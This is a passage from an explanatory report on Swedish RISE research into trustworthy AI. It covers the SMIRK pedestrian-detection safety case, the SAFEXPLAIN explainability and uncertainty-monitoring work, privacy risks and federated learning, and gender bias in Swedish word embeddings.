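All the images are synthetic, and apart from moving clouds, only scripted objects appear in a scene. Besides pedestrians, the only object in the training data was a cylinder, and the tests added four more shapes. SMIRK never had to tell a pedestrian from a deer or a signpost. The radar was also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and a basic spherical one for all shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

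The autoencoder couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so SMIRK skips that check for objects less than 10 metres away. If the network misidentifies an object there, only the simple rules can stop the car from braking. The team also left out deliberate attacks, because ISO 21448, the standard it followed for hazards from machine learning, excludes them. In earlier work, some of the same researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results, so the choice of simulator can also affect the findings.

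The companies in the project were very reluctant to put their names on anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most traces of who had contributed what and accepted that this weakened the study. This compromise is awkward for research on trustworthy AI because accountability is one of the EU experts' seven requirements. RISE tells users of the published code never to run SMIRK in a real vehicle and accepts no liability for it.

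### Later use, and VALU3S

SMIRK dates from 2022, and its detection network is small by today's standards, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of cars now on sale. The safety case may stay useful for longer, because other researchers can inspect and reuse all of it. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson present the system as a basis for research on testing and other aspects of trustworthy AI. According to AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, an extension adds 104 sequences with several pedestrians, whereas the original was limited to one. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error.

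RISE also coordinated VALU3S, a much broader EU project that helped pay for the ALTAI study of SMIRK. It ran from May 2020 to July 2023, with SEK 26.8 million from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, according to the agency's *ECSEL 2019 RIA VALUE3S*. The aim was to make it quicker and cheaper to check automated systems for safety, cybersecurity and privacy. RISE's *Verification and validation of automated systems' safety and security* lists the areas covered as cars, farming, railways, health care, aerospace and industrial robots. In *Verification and validation for complex automated systems*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research results service, coordinator Behrooz Sangchoolie names two main results: more than 40 tools that the partners built, improved and evaluated, and an online repository of methods and findings. The number of tools does not show how much time or money they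 saved, which would require a comparison with earlier testing.

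## Explainability, privacy and fairness: project reports and model experiments

SMIRK's safety cage rejects an object when a single number is too high, which does little to help an engineer find out what went wrong. RISE worked on this kind of problem from October 2022 to September 2025 in SAFEXPLAIN, a European project on explainable AI for cars, trains and spacecraft. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated the six partners, and RISE supplied the AI expertise. IKERLAN, a Spanish research centre, contributed functional safety expertise and ran the railway case. NavInfo Europe handled the car case, AIKO handled the space case, and exida Development provided tools and certification experts. RISE's project page, *Safe and explainable critical embedded systems based on AI*, lists a total budget of €3.7 million.

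The idea had appeared at RISE earlier. *Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks* (Borg, 2019), a set of slides for a January 2019 seminar, shows the motto "Safety first!" and then replaces it with explainability.

### Why a safety engineer wants explanations

Safety engineers should be able to trace a hazard to a safety requirement, then to the code that implements it, and then to the test that checks the code. With a neural network, they can trace no further than the weights. CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems* includes another conflict in its description of the project's aims. The standards expect deterministic software that passes or fails a test, while deep learning depends on its training data and partly on chance. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can score the same on a test set and still give different outputs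 for a rare image.

Javier Fernández of IKERLAN presented the partners' solution for the development process in the HiPEAC webinar *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*. The solution, *AI-FSM* (2024), is an annex that a company applies alongside its existing safety management. It extends the V-model, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests that match each level. The additions cover phases that ordinary software development doesn't have, such as choosing training data and training a model.

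RISE was the main contributor to EXPLib, a Python library of explanation techniques with guidance on where to use them in AI-FSM. IKERLAN and AIKO also contributed. According to RISE's *EXPLib*, the responsible unit is Human Centered AI, which belongs to the institute's mobility work and not to the Centre for Applied AI. In HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, Robert Lowe, a senior researcher in that unit, presented the approach as "explainability by design", which means planning explanations from the start instead of adding them to a finished model.

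One common explanation technique for images is occlusion. An engineer covers a small patch of a picture, runs the model again and notes how far its confidence falls. Repeating this for every patch gives a heat map of the regions that mattered. Explanations like this can help at several stages:

- When developers prepare the data, a heat map from an early model may show that it recognises pedestrians partly by the pavement under them. They then need pictures of people on other surfaces.
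- When they test the trained model, they can check whether it gets the right answer for a relevant reason.
- When they apply for certification, explanations can serve as evidence that an AI-based sensor has learned what it should. IKERLAN had this use in mind for trains, according to AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023).
- When the system is running, they can help diagnose faults, so that a backup can take over.

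A heat map is limited evidence because it shows which pixels influenced the model's output but not how, and a map can look sensible even when the output is wrong. EXPLib would also need more work before it could be a product. RISE calls it a research library and had not published a packaged release. RISE warns users that they are responsible for the stability and security of all the outside software EXPLib depends on, so a carmaker would have to assess that software too.

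### Three reasons to distrust a prediction

Much of what SAFEXPLAIN developed for running systems concerns confidence. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first 18 months, the partners identified ways to detect three problems:

- The input is unlike the training data, for example when a dog appears in front of a system that has only learned to identify people.
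- The input looks familiar, but the model still can't make a reliable prediction from it.
- The input doesn't contain enough information, for example because one object hides part of another.

It is useful to keep the two problems apart because they have different remedies. Suppose two networks estimate the chance that an object is a person. If both estimate 50 percent, the picture itself is probably ambiguous, and the car needs another camera angle or another sensor. If one estimates 99 percent and the other 1 percent, the networks disagree, and more training examples of that kind might resolve the disagreement. The average is 50 percent in both cases, so a system that passes on only the average hides the difference.

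*Managing Sources of Uncertainty in Utilizing AI in Development and Deployment* (Lowe, Ulan and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty in both the development and use of autonomous systems. A gap in the training data that goes unnoticed during development can later cause unreliable predictions on the road. Lowe and Ulan also worked with researchers including AIKO's Gabriele Giordana on a 2025 conference paper about distinguishing deliberate attacks on an object detector from natural sensor faults. This distinction helps responders decide whether to clean a dirty lens or call in a security team. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* lists the paper among the project's publications.

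The project's deep-learning toolkit, DLLib, which SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released in October 2025, implements several of these checks. It looks for anomalies in a model's input, its output and the activity of its internal layers, using variational autoencoders related to the one in SMIRK's safety cage. DLLib also adapts redundancy, an old safety technique in which engineers often run the same calculation on two computers and compare the results. This catches hardware faults but not mistakes in the network, because identical copies make the same mistakes. DLLib therefore alters the image slightly, in ways that shouldn't change its meaning, and runs the model on each version. Differing answers indicate a problem, though the model may still be wrong when all the answers agree.

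Much of this work is monitoring rather than explainability, which is usually defined as giving reasons that a particular audience can understand. An engineer can use an uncertainty score to decide not to rely on a prediction, but the score doesn't explain the prediction. SAFEXPLAIN's explanations are mainly for developers and certifiers, whereas Englund, a co-author of the project's *SAFEXPLAIN* (2023), had earlier imagined a car explaining itself to its driver. The obvious experiment would be to give certifiers a faulty model, with and without explanations, and count how often they find the fault. The project's public descriptions don't mention such a test.

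### What the car, rail and space demonstrations measured

The partners distinguished three roles for AI in a safety system: supplying extra information, intervening in how the system manages safety, and carrying out the safety function itself. The last is the hardest to certify. In the project's small "Core Demo", AI influences a decision but doesn't make it alone, according to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). The webinar announcement, HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems*, rightly calls its three examples "toy examples". Larger demonstrators followed in September 2025.

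In the space demonstrator, a spacecraft approaches a satellite and a neural network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* explains that this is difficult because the images are grey, mostly low-resolution and taken in changing light. AIKO simulated the approach live at a project event and added sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberate disturbances to the model. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected every anomaly the company had injected.

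This is the most definite result from the three cases, but AIKO doesn't say how many anomalies there were. If there was one of each kind, detecting all three would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If there were 300 and all were detected, the upper limit would be about 1 percent. AIKO also gives no figure for false alarms, and a detector that sounded the alarm all the time would have caught every anomaly. AIKO chose the faults and reported the outcome itself. Its conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality" goes well beyond what a simulation of this kind can show.

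The car demonstrator runs in CARLA, a driving simulator. One component detects lanes and objects, another applies fixed rules to decide when to brake or warn of a collision, and a supervisor monitors perception quality. A display shows detections and warnings live. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes the demonstrator as enabling robust autonomous driving, but its summary does not report how many collisions, missed objects or needless stops occurred. SMIRK's developers published such numbers, which revealed the problem with the road worker.

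For trains, the 2023 plan was to detect people and obstacles on the track and near the doors, and to estimate their distance. IKERLAN meant to simulate the algorithms' inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive equipment. By July 2025, the version in the Core Demo was instead meant to help find anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics. Neither description includes a detection rate.

exida Development also published a set of test situations for all three fields, *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025). A triggering condition is a circumstance that can set off dangerous behaviour in a system that has no fault in the ordinary sense, such as low sun shining into a camera. The catalogue could turn out to be one of the more durable results, because other teams can run their own systems through the same situations and compare them.

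The project's purpose was certification, but its outcome is less clear than its aims. The partners planned for exida's experts to review the solutions and for outside experts to assess them independently. At month 18 they reported that "relevant entities", which they did not name, had judged the safety lifecycle favourably. Such approval of a development process falls far short of certifying a braking system or a train.

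### Privacy: what a trained model gives away

The ALTAI study of SMIRK showed that storing images for traceability reduces privacy to some extent. A trained model can also leak its training data. In the simplest attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person was in that data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen before, so the attacker submits the person's record and checks whether the confidence is unusually high. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis. In model inversion, the attacker tries to recover the training examples themselves. Large language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word.

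The best-known guarantee against such leaks, the kind the Centre's privacy group looks for, is differential privacy. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record, and a training procedure *M* that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns almost nothing about that person. With ε = 5 it is about 148, which is a weak guarantee. Developers get a smaller ε by adding more noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

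In federated learning, the Centre's other privacy-related area and the method planned for SMIRK-Federated, one standard round goes like this:

1. A server sends the current model to a selection of clients, which may be cars, phones or hospitals.
2. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. Each client returns its new weights, but not the data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting clients with more data more heavily, and starts the next round with the result.

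If client *k* has *n_k* of the *n* training examples and returns weights *w_k*, the new model is *w* = Σ (*n_k*/*n*) *w_k*.

Federated learning keeps raw data out of a central database, but the model updates can still leak it. For example, a client might train a very small model, *y* = *wx* + *b*, on a single example *x*. The gradient, which is used to adjust the parameters, is *gx* for *w* and *g* for *b*, where *g* depends on the error. A server that receives both values can divide the first by the second to recover *x* exactly, unless *g* is zero. Larger networks and batches make recovery harder but don't rule it out. Systems that guard against this encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, or add noise for differential privacy.

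Differences between clients' data cause another difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has one parameter *w* and two clients have equal amounts of data. Client A's error is *w*², and client B's is 9(*w* − 10)². The total error is lowest at *w* = 9, where it is 90. But if each client trains until its own error is as low as possible, A returns 0 and B returns 10, and the server averages them to 5, where the total error is 250. Training for less time between averages reduces the problem but requires more communication. Even at the best shared value, A's error is 81, though it could reach 0 by training alone.

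One response is to keep several shared models on the server instead of one. Edvin Listo Zec of RISE took this approach with Martin Isaksson and others in *Adaptive Expert Models for Federated Learning* (2023). Each client mostly trains the model that best suits its data but sometimes tries another, so that a poor early choice doesn't become permanent. A "mixture of experts" then weights the models' outputs for each client. In tests on image benchmarks with very uneven data, accuracy was up to about 30 percent better than with earlier federated methods.

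It was at most about 4 percent better than a model that a client trained alone.

The second comparison is the one that matters to a hospital deciding whether to take part, since it would be weighing a modest gain against the cost of joining and some risk of leakage. The researchers also created the clients by splitting standard datasets, so they chose how the data was uneven. Real hospitals use different scanners, label images differently and drop out of the network. The experiment is good evidence about accuracy under controlled conditions, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn from the updates.

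### Fairness: names and occupations in Swedish

In *Gender Bias in Pretrained Swedish Embeddings* (2019), Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Olsson, then at RISE, tested language models for gender bias. An embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that a model learns from the contexts in which the word appears in large amounts of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

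Sahlgren and Olsson matched first names with occupations in several ready-made Swedish embeddings. The test resembles a realistic risk, since a recruitment tool that relies on such embeddings could rank an applicant named Anna nearer to "nurse" and one named Erik nearer to "engineer" from their names alone. The older embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, showed the most bias, while contextual language models, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, showed the least.

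They also tried a debiasing method proposed by other researchers, but it made no difference to the matching. The best-known method of this type finds a "gender direction" *g* from pairs such as "he" and "she", scales it to length 1, and removes that component from a word's vector: *w′* = *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*. A likely reason for the failure is that gender isn't confined to one direction. Women's names appear in texts similar to those that mention occupations in which most workers are women, so the vectors for these names and occupations can remain close after the subtraction.

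Whether the original link counts as bias depends on how the model is used. Most nurses in Sweden are women, and a historian studying old newspapers may want a model that reflects this, but a recruiter shouldn't want it to affect an individual application. A similarity score doesn't show whether the link is appropriate for a particular use, a problem Borg and colleagues also faced when they had to define fairness for ALTAI. The study also doesn't test a recruitment system, and a model with a small bias in its vectors could still produce unfair rankings after further training.

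Its results reflect the technology of 2019. Chatbots built on today's language models write whole assessments of a person, so a current version of the test would give a model applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the recommendations. The same method applied to SMIRK would have meant dressing both a man and a woman in the road worker's clothes.
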